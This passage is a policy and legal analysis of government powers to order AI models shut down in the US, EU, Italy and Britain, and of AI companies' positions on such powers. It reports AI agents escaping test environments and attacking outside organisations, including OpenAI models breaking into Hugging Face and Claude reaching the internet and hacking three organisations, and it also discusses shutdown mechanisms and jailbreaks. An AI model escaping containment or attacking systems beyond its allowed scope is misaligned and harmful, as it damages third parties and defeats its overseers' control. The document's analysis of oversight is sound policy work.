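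A customer who won such a case might not help anyone else. In September 2026 a federal judge in Montana found that a state law against AI-made images of election candidates probably violated the First Amendment. Her order protected only the people who had sued, because a recent Supreme Court ruling had rejected broader injunctions, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit* (2026). A lawsuit by the company is therefore more likely to bring a model back for everyone.

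### Act now, hear the company later

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take a person's property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth applies the same rule to states such as California. Due process normally means notice and a hearing before the government acts, but emergencies are an old exception. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize and destroy 47 barrels of poultry that its inspectors considered rotten, without first giving the cold-storage company a hearing. The company could sue afterwards if the inspectors were wrong.

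A 1981 case about strip mining is even closer. Congress had told the Interior Department to halt any mine that broke the rules and put the public in immediate danger. The Supreme Court upheld this power, although mine owners got no hearing beforehand, because the law set specific standards and provided quick review afterward. The department had to answer a request for temporary relief within five days, and an order lapsed after 30 days unless there had been a public hearing.

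On this reasoning, an immediate order against runaway agents would almost certainly be constitutional. The weak point of H.R. 9917 is what happens afterwards, because the Secretary could reject a company's request by not responding, and the bill guarantees no hearing on the order itself. An appeals court normally works from the agency's written record and hears no witnesses. A judge might find this process adequate for a shutdown of a week but inadequate once it had lasted two months.

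The exception would not cover the unwelcome chatbot, because nothing about it is urgent. Its maker would be entitled to know the government's reasons and to reply before the order took effect. This right applies even in national security cases. President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and rebut it. Anthropic could have cited this case in June.

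Congress has more freedom when it names a company in a statute. TikTok argued in its *Petition for Review of Constitutionality* (2024) that the law entitled any other company to notice and a public report on the danger, but gave TikTok neither. The appeals court rejected all of TikTok's constitutional claims, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*. The Supreme Court considered only the free-speech claim, so it has not ruled on the others.

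### Would the government have to pay?

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. An order to stop a business is usually not a taking. In 1887 the Supreme Court refused compensation to a Kansas brewer whose brewery had lost most of its value when the state banned alcohol. During the Second World War, the government ordered gold mines to close so that miners would move to more useful work. The owners sued for compensation and lost in 1958 because the government had never taken over the mines.

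Coal mine owners won compensation when the government seized and ran their mines to prevent a strike. The government would probably also have to pay if it moved a model's weights to its own data centre and used them, but it would probably owe nothing if it only shut the model down.

In cases that fall between these, judges weigh the economic damage, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. The company with runaway agents has a very weak claim, since nobody has a right to profit from a product that is attacking others. The maker of the unwelcome chatbot has a stronger claim, particularly if the order lasts for years, but it would do better to get the order cancelled than to seek compensation.

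Customers are even less likely to be compensated. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that sued the US, claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). In 1923 the Supreme Court denied compensation to a company that had contracted to buy steel cheaply and lost the deal when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's whole output. The Court reasoned that the government had taken the steel and not the contract.

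### Truman's steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, because neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him that power. Courts still use Justice Robert Jackson's account from that case, which says that presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president goes against Congress's wishes.

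If enacted, H.R. 9917 would give a shutdown order the strongest legal basis. Without such a law, even an order against runaway agents might be unlawful, although a judge would be reluctant to block it while the attack continued. The maker of the unwelcome chatbot could win solely because no law authorized the order, without a ruling on whether the chatbot's answers were speech.

Congress considered and rejected a power to seize factories in 1947, which counted against Truman. Congress has not yet passed H.R. 9917, but this is much weaker evidence of its wishes because bills often wait for years. The Senate's refusal to pass Kennedy's bill is even weaker evidence, because that bill would not have given the government power to order anything.

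Officials would therefore try to find their authority in an older statute, as Lutnick did. The main obstacle is the major questions doctrine, under which Chief Justice Roberts demanded clear permission from Congress in the tariff case. In 2022 the Supreme Court used the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from pushing power companies away from coal. In 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

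Mark and Scher conclude that no agency has general authority to restrict access to frontier models, and that Congress must grant it explicitly. They are probably right about orders that cut off Americans, but their conclusion is less certain for orders that cut off foreign customers, because only three justices applied the doctrine in the tariff case. Rozenshtein also thinks Congress has to set standards and a process if the government wants to switch models on and off.

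### Punishing a critic

An official may not use a lawful power to punish someone for speaking. Under a test from 1977, the challenger must show that protected speech was a substantial reason for the official's action. The government can still win by proving that it would have taken the same action without the speech.

An AI company could bring a First Amendment retaliation claim without showing that a chatbot's answers are speech, because the company's own public statements certainly are. If an official shut down a chatbot because its maker's chief executive had criticised the president, the company could rely on that criticism alone as the protected speech. In 2024 the Supreme Court also ruled unanimously that officials may not punish a critic by pressuring the businesses it depends on, which would cover threats to a company's cloud host.

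The June order shows how hard such a claim could be to prove. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful AI Models?* reports that Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk, which one federal judge found was likely retaliation for the company's speech. Rozenshtein writes that Defense Secretary Hegseth celebrated the June order and that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. Just Security said it was unclear why officials had singled out Anthropic.

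All this is suspicious, but the government could have pointed to the flaw that Amazon reported. Hegseth's pleasure is weak evidence of the motives of Lutnick, who signed the letter. A judge would have needed internal messages or testimony to decide.

In the runaway case, the government would win even if the official who ordered the shutdown hated the company, because any competent official would have given the same order. The maker of the unwelcome chatbot should win if the official openly gave the real reason for the order. A careful official would instead cite a jailbreak, since every frontier model can probably be jailbroken. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that a single official's decision can silence an entire model. A law that lets officials act on any flaw would make such a decision easier to defend, because they could nearly always claim that they would have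 given the same order anyway.

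## How would shutdown powers apply to foreign AI services?

A company in California has to take an American shutdown order seriously even if it expects to win in court, but a company in Hangzhou may not have to. A British or Italian order to the California company can be just as hard to enforce. A government can still send a foreign provider an order and hope it has some reason to obey. Otherwise, the government has to act on the companies that connect the service to local users, such as app stores, payment firms, network operators and cloud hosts.

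### Through the provider or around it

The provider can shut off service to a country most thoroughly, because it can use payment cards, phone numbers and internet addresses to identify customers there, then close its app, website and API to all of them at once. The usual, simpler method is a geoblock, which refuses connections from the country's internet addresses. A geoblock is inexpensive and doesn't affect customers elsewhere, but anyone can get around it with a VPN (virtual private network), a service that makes a user appear to be in another country.

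If the provider refuses to act, the government can tell Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores. That stops new installations and updates, but the website and the copies already on people's phones keep working. When Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their American stores in early 2025, people who had the app went on using it.

Payment firms can stop handling subscriptions. This does not affect free users, and a provider that cares more about gaining users than about revenue in one country can tolerate the lost revenue for a long time.

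Network operators can block the service's internet addresses, which affects both its app and its website. People can get around the block with a VPN, and some get around it without trying. The Internet Services Providers' Association, a British trade body, warned that an order covering only local internet providers would probably fail for people who use Private Relay, an Apple feature that hides which sites they visit. Blocking also misses people who use the model inside another company's product. If an American firm builds a blocked model into its accounting software, a British accountant's computer contacts only that firm. The request to the model then travels between two sets of servers in the United States.

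A cloud host can stop the model from running, which none of the others can do. But the government needs authority over the host, which gives the United States a large advantage because Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all American. A European government could order a data centre on its own territory to stop running a model, but the provider could probably serve the same customers from another country.

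Most of these measures keep residents from using a foreign model. They would not protect a hospital from AI agents that had escaped abroad and were attacking its computers, because the agents would not need an app store or a subscription to reach those computers. In that emergency, the government would need help from the provider, the host or the provider's home government.

### The European Union's power to "request"

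The European Union has the clearest legal power over foreign models. Its AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based, and most foreign providers must appoint a representative in the EU. The European Commission may request that a provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 93*). This power took effect on August 2, 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 93*).

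The Commission would normally start by requesting information. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 91* requires the request to state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. The Commission can then evaluate the model itself. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 92*, it may appoint independent experts and request access through the API or to the source code. Before requesting any measure, the Commission's AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of one of the riskiest models offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that commitment legally binding and close the matter. Lutnick's bargain with Anthropic ended similarly, but no statute set out the procedure.

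Providers must comply with these requests. Under Article 101 of the Act, a provider that fails to carry out a requested measure can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a firm with $50 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, the same as the maximum penalty the American AI Kill Switch Act would impose after 75 days of refusal.

Article 93 allows the Commission to request measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about an EU-wide danger, but it does not repeat that condition for withdrawing the model altogether. Read literally, the article would let the Commission take a model off the market on weaker evidence than it would need to ask for better safeguards, as long as the withdrawal was "necessary and appropriate". European courts would be unlikely to accept this, because EU law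 requires measures to be proportionate. The Commission must also normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before it acts, though it can skip this step in an emergency.

Mondaq questions how the EU's shutdown powers would work in practice when a model runs outside the EU but causes harm inside it. The concern is justified for providers with no business in Europe, because the Commission would struggle to collect a fine from them. It is much less of a problem with OpenAI or Anthropic, which have European offices and customers. EU product rules also let authorities have a website blocked as a last resort, so they could act against a dangerous chatbot even if its provider refused to withdraw it.

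### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission may soon have reason to use these powers. It plans to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The OpenAI case concerns the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during security tests and attacked three organisations. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* explains that a testing partner, Irregular, had misconfigured an environment that was meant to be simulated, and that Claude got into the organisations' systems mostly through simple weaknesses such as poor passwords.

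The Commission sent each company two requests for information and received their replies by November 24. It wants to know how many incidents there were, whether any affected European organisations, and how the companies have changed their risk assessments since. Its spokesman has confirmed only that officials are studying the answers.

The companies' best defence is that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as replying that the Act does not apply during the test phase but does apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. American lawyers would have almost the same argument over the testing exclusion in H.R. 9917.

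The official's reading makes sense as policy, but under the Act's text the exemption depends on whether the model is on the market, not on whether it stays in its test environment. The Commission has better arguments elsewhere in the Act. Article 55 requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the risks that come from *developing* them, which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also does not cover a model that is already on sale, even if the company was only testing it. The companies therefore have a decent case for models they had not yet released and a poor one for the rest. Both have also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which commits them to reducing risks and reporting serious incidents.

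A withdrawal would probably achieve little in either case, because the models did their hacking while the companies or their partners were testing them. If the Commission took those models away from European customers, OpenAI could still test them in the United States, where they could escape and attack a European company. A binding promise to contain tests better would be far more useful. The Commission will also have to consider President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms and would probably treat a withdrawal as an attack on one.

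### Italy's orders to OpenAI and DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has acted against several foreign AI companies, including OpenAI in 2023 and DeepSeek in 2025. It used the EU's privacy law, which lets a regulator forbid a company from processing people's personal data. A chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type, so such an order comes close to banning the service.

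On March 30, 2023, the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal information to train its models, did not tell people about it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI disagreed but blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day and offered refunds to paying subscribers. The Garante then published conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI met enough of them to restore the service on April 28, after adding privacy notices, a form for objecting to the use of personal data, and an age check.

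During those four weeks Italians could still reach ChatGPT through a VPN. They could also use the same family of models without one, because OpenAI had blocked its chatbot but not its API. An Italian developer quickly put up a substitute called PizzaGPT, and Microsoft's Bing kept offering a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology. The order changed how OpenAI treated its users, as the Garante wanted, but it would not have kept a dangerous model away from Italians.

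In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot became one of the most downloaded apps in the world. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the company what personal data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. The app disappeared from Italian app stores. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante found this reply wholly unsatisfactory and on January 30 ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data immediately.

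Italians who had already installed the app could generally keep using it, and the website remained accessible. DeepSeek had also published the weights of its main model ten days earlier, and the order did not affect them.

OpenAI and DeepSeek had received similar orders from the same regulator under the same law. OpenAI had paying customers in Italy and wanted many more across Europe, where other regulators were watching. DeepSeek had less to lose, because its chatbot was free and it had no European office. These are only two cases, but they fit how other firms have behaved. Starlink and TikTok also made their largest concessions to governments that could keep them out of a market they wanted.

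### Britain's missing switch

Britain can already have a foreign website blocked, but the law makes this difficult. Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, the regulator Ofcom can ask a court for a "service restriction order" against companies that support a site. RPC's *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act* explains that in practice this means making payment firms and advertisers withdraw. If that would not be enough to prevent significant harm, Ofcom can ask for an "access restriction order", which can require internet providers to block the site.

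Ofcom reached the limits of these powers when it investigated a suicide forum run from the United States, which campaigners have linked to more than 130 deaths in Britain. The forum had a geoblock, but registered British users could still log in without a VPN, so in May 2026 Ofcom fined the provider £950,000 and prepared to seek a block. After the provider fixed the geoblock, Ofcom (2026) announced that it had no legal options left, because a court can order a block only while a site is breaking the Act. Ofcom had considered asking for an order that would take effect automatically if the geoblock were ever lifted, but the Act does not provide for one.

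The provider did not pay the fine by the deadline, and Ofcom cannot have a site blocked for that alone. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, a much higher share than the AI Act allows. But Ofcom admits in *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (2026) that collecting the money is much harder when a company has no British assets and may depend on whether a foreign court recognises the British judgment. American courts have traditionally refused to enforce other countries' penalties.

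A large AI company would be easier to fine than the forum, because it would probably have assets in Britain. The Act's purpose is a more serious limitation. Parliament wrote the Act to protect people from illegal and harmful material on social media, search engines and similar sites, so it would not obviously cover an AI model that was breaking into the electricity grid. A company could also satisfy the Act by geoblocking Britain, even if its model continued the break-in.

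Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a power designed for such emergencies. His *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would let the Secretary of State direct the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running in one. Eleven other MPs, including two Conservatives, supported it.

To issue a direction, the minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of important computer systems, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. The minister would have to explain the direction to Parliament within seven days. Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line open to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. If an operator refused, officials could close the premises and turn the systems off themselves. The High Court could later cancel the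 requirements or order compensation.

This is in some ways a better design than H.R. 9917, which requires no exercises and sets no deadline for telling the legislature. But nearly all the British duties fall on data centres, and the definition comes from regulations that deal with services in Britain. A minister could use the power to shut down a model running in Britain, but nobody in Britain could switch off a model running in Virginia, even if it had British customers.

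In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the House of Lords. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* quotes him calling it a "vital safety net". The government rejected the idea on September 11. A spokesperson said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026). The government preferred to rely on companies' own responsibility, its AI Security Institute and stronger cyber defences.

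The headline of Hale (2026), *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US*, quotes a much more alarmed version of this argument, that a British off switch would not protect against superintelligent AI built in America.

The government is right that a British shutdown power could not stop AI in general. But Clement-Jones makes the narrower point that ministers lack a clear power to shut down a dangerous system inside Britain, and such a power would be useful even if systems abroad kept running. A compromised system in a British data centre would be within the government's jurisdiction, yet under present law ministers might have to rely on the operator to shut it down voluntarily.

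Officials seem to have been less certain in private. A week before the rejection, Howse reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (2026) that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security. In October the government added AI provisions to the bill, and people disagree about how much they do. Smith warned in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refused. The bill might cover a developer just because a British energy company used its model. Miller complained in *Cyber security* that the new AI clause only lets the government gather information after somebody loses control of an AI agent. Smith and Miller may be describing different provisions, but neither describes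 a power to order a shutdown.

In early December, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds also warned that Britain might lose access to foreign developers' models if it forced them to accept independent testing. He said having "no one to regulate" is as bad as having no regulation (Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States.

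Those figures give Reynolds some support, since the EU has stricter rules and more delays, but they also mean that about nine in ten releases reached the EU on time. His argument is stronger against compulsory testing, which takes a developer time and money for every model, than against an emergency power, which imposes almost no burden until a minister uses it.

### Chinese services in the United States

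American officials have a power over foreign technology that they could not use on Anthropic. Under a 2019 executive order based on IEEPA, the Commerce Department can prohibit dealings in information and communications technology from a "foreign adversary", such as China or Russia, if those dealings pose an unacceptable risk to national security. The rules cover software and online services as well as equipment.

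The department first used them to ban a company's products in June 2024, when it prohibited Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, from selling to Americans. It gave Kaspersky until the end of September to stop sending updates to existing customers. Kaspersky closed its American business and moved its customers to another company's product. People could legally keep running the old program, but antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates.

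A hosted chatbot from China would be easier to stop than downloaded software, because customers have no copy to keep using. The Commerce Department could prohibit app stores, payment firms and cloud hosts from dealing with the provider, as it tried with TikTok in 2020. It would have to send the company an initial finding and normally allow 30 days for a reply, so this process would be slower than Lutnick's letter.

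The rules are also subject to IEEPA's protection for informational materials, which helped to defeat the first TikTok ban. There was little reason to consider antivirus software informational, but there is more reason to consider a chatbot's answers informational, so the government would be safest basing its case on where users' data goes. It could not easily use the 2024 TikTok law instead, because apart from ByteDance's own products, that law covers only apps that let users see what other users post, which ordinary chatbots don't do.

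So far, the most common American response to DeepSeek has been to ban it from government devices, which leaves everyone else free to use the app. Texas did so on January 31, 2025, New York and Virginia followed in February, and parts of the Commerce Department told their staff not to use it. These bans are easy to impose, because a government can decide what its employees install on its own phones, and they raise few constitutional problems. The judge in the WeChat case had suggested this kind of ban as a milder alternative.

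DeepSeek's weights are much harder to deal with. The company released its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone copy, change or sell it. Within two weeks, Microsoft and Amazon were offering R1 from their own data centres. An American order to DeepSeek could close its app and website in the United States, but DeepSeek could not withdraw those copies, because it has no connection to them and no list of who has them.

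The government could instead order Microsoft and Amazon to stop offering the model, and Hugging Face to take down the files. The supply-chain rules might well allow this, since they cover technology that a Chinese company designed, no matter who runs it. They also cover a person's "use" of such technology, so in theory the department could forbid Americans from running R1 on their own computers, though it would have no practical way of finding anyone who did.

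The government would also have weaker reasons to shut down a copy of DeepSeek's model running in Microsoft's data centre. The main complaint about DeepSeek's app was that it sent Americans' data to China, but this copy sends nothing there. Officials would have to argue that the weights themselves were dangerous, perhaps because they contained a hidden flaw or made it too easy to write malicious code. If they argued that the model repeated Chinese propaganda, they would be objecting to its content, and a judge would apply strict scrutiny.

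### When the provider's own government cuts off the service

Britain, Italy and the EU have to find ways to influence AI companies in California, while the US government needs only to write to them, as it did in June 2026. Whatever the legal basis, Lutnick meant to keep Anthropic's models from foreigners, and a British hospital or a French bank had no more right to be heard about it than a Chinese intelligence agency. The British and French governments could complain, but they could not order Anthropic to keep serving customers in their countries.

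Customers can do little about this by contract. Mondaq quotes Anthropic's standard terms, which let the company suspend a service if the law prohibits providing it, and exclude any liability for the customer's losses. Running the model in a British data centre does not protect customers from the US government either, because the provider can connect from abroad and shut it down. Local hosting may help with data protection law, which is a common reason for wanting it.

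Mondaq advises businesses to prepare for a shutdown by arranging a second provider, keeping manual procedures, or using older models, which governments have less reason to shut down. It warns that British rules already require some organisations to plan for foreseeable interruptions, and that after June nobody can call a shutdown unforeseeable. A second provider can protect a business against an order aimed at one company, but not against a dispute between the US government and the business's own government if both providers are American.

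This is why the June order strengthened calls for domestic AI. On June 16, four days after Lutnick's letter, MPs voted 255 to 77 against a proposal to make the British government publish a strategy for reducing the risks of relying on foreign technology (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). Ministers have since moved closer to the view of the proposal's supporters. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, calls dependence on foreign technology a question of "democratic power", because voters have no control over technology that their government cannot control. Reynolds wants a British "sovereign capability".

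Neither minister can get this quickly. According to Smith, Britain has no developer of its own that makes general-purpose models, and access to the best American and Chinese ones matters for defending computer systems as well as for business. France has Mistral, but an American order could still cut off a European developer that rents its computers from Amazon or Microsoft. To be safe from such an order, a country would need its own developer, its own cloud host and a supply of chips. American companies design most of those chips, but if Nvidia is right that its chips contain no kill switch, Washington cannot switch off the ones it has already let Nvidia sell.

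Open-weight models are a cheaper way to gain independence. A hospital that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever happens between governments, because nobody abroad can take it back. The hospital would have to accept a somewhat less capable model and find the machines and staff to run it. Because these models are so hard to shut down in an emergency, they are attractive to anyone who fears a shutdown. Each order like the one in June therefore gives foreign customers another reason to switch to them.

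For a government that wants to give the order, the possibilities come out roughly as follows. "Home" means in that government's own country.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| **Home firm, home users** | It can order the firm to stop, and the firm can cut off everyone | It can make the firm take down the download and local hosts stop offering the model; saved copies keep running |
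| **Home firm, foreign users** | It can have them cut off, as in June 2026, and their own governments cannot prevent it | It can stop the firm from publishing new weights; copies abroad keep running |
| **Foreign firm, home users** | The firm will probably obey if it wants the market; otherwise app stores, payment firms and network operators can make access harder, but VPN users get through | It can order local hosts to stop offering the model; it has no practical way to find private copies |
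| **Foreign firm, foreign users** | It can do nothing directly unless the firm depends on a home cloud host; it has to ask the other government | It can do almost nothing |

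## Where do AI companies stand on a government shutdown power?

Most of the models that these governments might want to stop belong to American companies. Two of these companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have published detailed proposals for regulating AI companies, and both want binding federal safety rules. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block a dangerous model, while OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that the developer keep the final decision.

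BBC's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) reports that neither company immediately responded when asked about the AI Kill Switch Act on the day its sponsors introduced it.

Much of what AI companies have said about stopping their models concerns a shutdown capability they would use at their own discretion, so it does not show that they support government shutdown orders.

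### Anthropic's conditions

On June 10, Anthropic asked for the government to have the power to block AI models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Two days later, the government took two of Anthropic's models offline. OpenAI had released its own proposal on June 2.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published with the proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models to airliners. He wants the government to be able to block the release of any model that fails safety tests, or reverse the release if the model is already on sale. He would limit the power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

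The proposal itself is more cautious. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) offers legislators a range of options. In one of them, a government agency could act if:

- a developer had not completed and published the required risk reports or outside evaluation
- the outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
- the evaluator did not get enough time or access
- the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

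The agency could then seek fines or stop the developer from releasing more models until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict access to a model that people were already using.

Anthropic also lists ways to keep the agency from overreaching. Legislators could require it to go to court for any remedy, except in an emergency, when it could issue temporary orders that would lapse unless a court upheld them. They could also bar it from acting on its own assessment of the risk and require it to treat equally capable models alike.

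Under these rules, Lutnick could hardly have issued the June order, because nobody has published an evaluation that found a catastrophic risk in Fable 5, and officials left comparable models alone. Anthropic obeyed anyway, but repeated in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe models only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had published its conditions before the order, so it did not invent them to fight it. Still, a company can support a power in principle and object every time officials use it, and one order is not enough to tell whether Anthropic would.

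The framework's weakness is speed. If legislators forbade the agency to rely on its own judgment and a company's AI agents escaped, officials might have to wait for the company or its evaluator to report the danger in writing. By contrast, H.R. 9917 lets the Secretary of Homeland Security decide that an incident has happened. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the framework, acknowledges that its plans for loss of control are less developed and lists infrastructure for "containing or shutting down such systems" as a direction for further work.

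Anthropic's proposal is broader than the bill in one respect. Both use a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, but Anthropic's would also cover a company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, even if it has little to sell yet.

### OpenAI's own switch

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would make developers submit their most capable models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation before release. The center would test each model and recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If the center did not finish in time, the developer could release the model without penalty. The plan would therefore give officials no power to stop a model, even if they found it dangerous.

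OpenAI's position has changed since its models broke into Hugging Face in July. In August, OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* called for preventing harm before it occurs instead of relying mainly on accountability afterwards. Chris Lehane, who runs the company's global affairs, went further in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). He wants governments to set shared standards for when AI development should slow or stop, and he expects OpenAI to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", even if the company would have written it differently.

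This is compatible with OpenAI supporting a shutdown power, but it does not endorse one. Lehane does not name H.R. 9917 or say who should be able to order a company to stop. He endorses four California bills on safety assessors, auditors, children's use of chatbots and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. He describes OpenAI itself making the decision to stop its own systems.

In a letter of September 2, OpenAI told two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, that its engineers were developing automated shutdown capabilities. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026), an automated alert currently calls in researchers and security engineers, who pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI wants severe problems to eventually trigger a shutdown without waiting for a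 person.

The models that attacked Hugging Face were loose for four days, so a reliable 30-minute rule would be a large improvement, and it would probably be faster than any government order. But officials would have to trust OpenAI's account of whether the rule had worked, and the company did not give the two legislators the logs they requested from the July breach. Casar replied that OpenAI had also not said whether it would commit to safeguards that guaranteed it would not happen again. He gave the company until September 15 to answer in full.

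### Calls for a slower pace

On September 12, Amodei called on the industry to develop AI capabilities more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). President Trump was suspicious and asked when business leaders had ever requested regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

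A company that slows down alone loses customers to its competitors, but it would lose far fewer if a rule slowed them all. A shutdown order may take only one company's product off the market, so that company has little reason to welcome it. Hassabis and Musk could therefore want a slower industry and still oppose H.R. 9917.

A chief executive who calls for federal "regulation" might mean H.R. 9917, the Frontier Act, or a law with no shutdown power. The Frontier Act, another House bill, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN.

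In July 2026, Microsoft and Nvidia joined Hugging Face, Palantir and others in an alliance to "build and share open tools", according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). OpenAI wants safety rules to cover only the few laboratories at the frontier, and Lehane warns against turning those rules into a policy on open weights. A shutdown law limited to those laboratories would not cover most downloadable models.

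### What has changed since 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to define the risks it would consider intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Each company set its own limits, and the commitments gave no government the right to order a shutdown, though some news reports called them a kill switch.

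California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did trade associations including TechNet and Chamber of Progress. OpenAI wrote that the bill could drive engineers out of California and that Congress should deal with the national security risks. Supporters of open models objected that developers couldn't shut down other people's copies, and legislators limited the requirement to copies the developer controlled.

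Anthropic's letters were more mixed. The company first asked legislators to remove most of the state's power to act before harm occurred. After they amended the bill, it told Governor Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Musk supported the bill. The legislature passed it despite what TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’* calls "fierce industry opposition", but Newsom vetoed it.

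By November 2025 the companies were more open to regulation, at least to the milder SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure. In a letter opposing a federal ban on state AI laws, Matsui (2025) counted Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among the companies that thought SB 53 was the right direction.

Anthropic has moved furthest on government power. In 2024 it did not want the state to intervene much before harm occurred, but now it wants the federal government to be able to stop a model before it causes harm. Amodei says nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have missed the important ones. He thinks the first Mythos model's hacking abilities settled that question. OpenAI has also changed its position, and says it now supports some California bills it previously declined to endorse.

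The two companies still disagree about when federal law should override state laws. Anthropic wants Congress to override them only if it passes a federal law at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework. OpenAI's June plan would have Congress override state laws on the same frontier risks. If Congress enacted that plan as written, the new law could cancel a California shutdown power without creating a federal one.

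### The Pentagon's fear of the vendor

The Pentagon was worried that an AI company might switch off a model the military used, at a time when some officials were looking for ways to switch models off themselves. The military had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited its use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and the company refused to drop those limits when Defense Secretary Hegseth demanded unrestricted use.

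On February 27 and March 3, 2026, the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told every federal agency to stop using its products. It also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even non-military business, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that Hegseth had made separate designations under two statutes. The company challenged one in California and the other in the federal appeals court in Washington.

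Anthropic won in California in August, when Judge Rita Lin found that the designation before her was invalid under the statute and was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public criticism. In her order, she called the government's evidence "slim". Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her finding that officials wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no real basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model.

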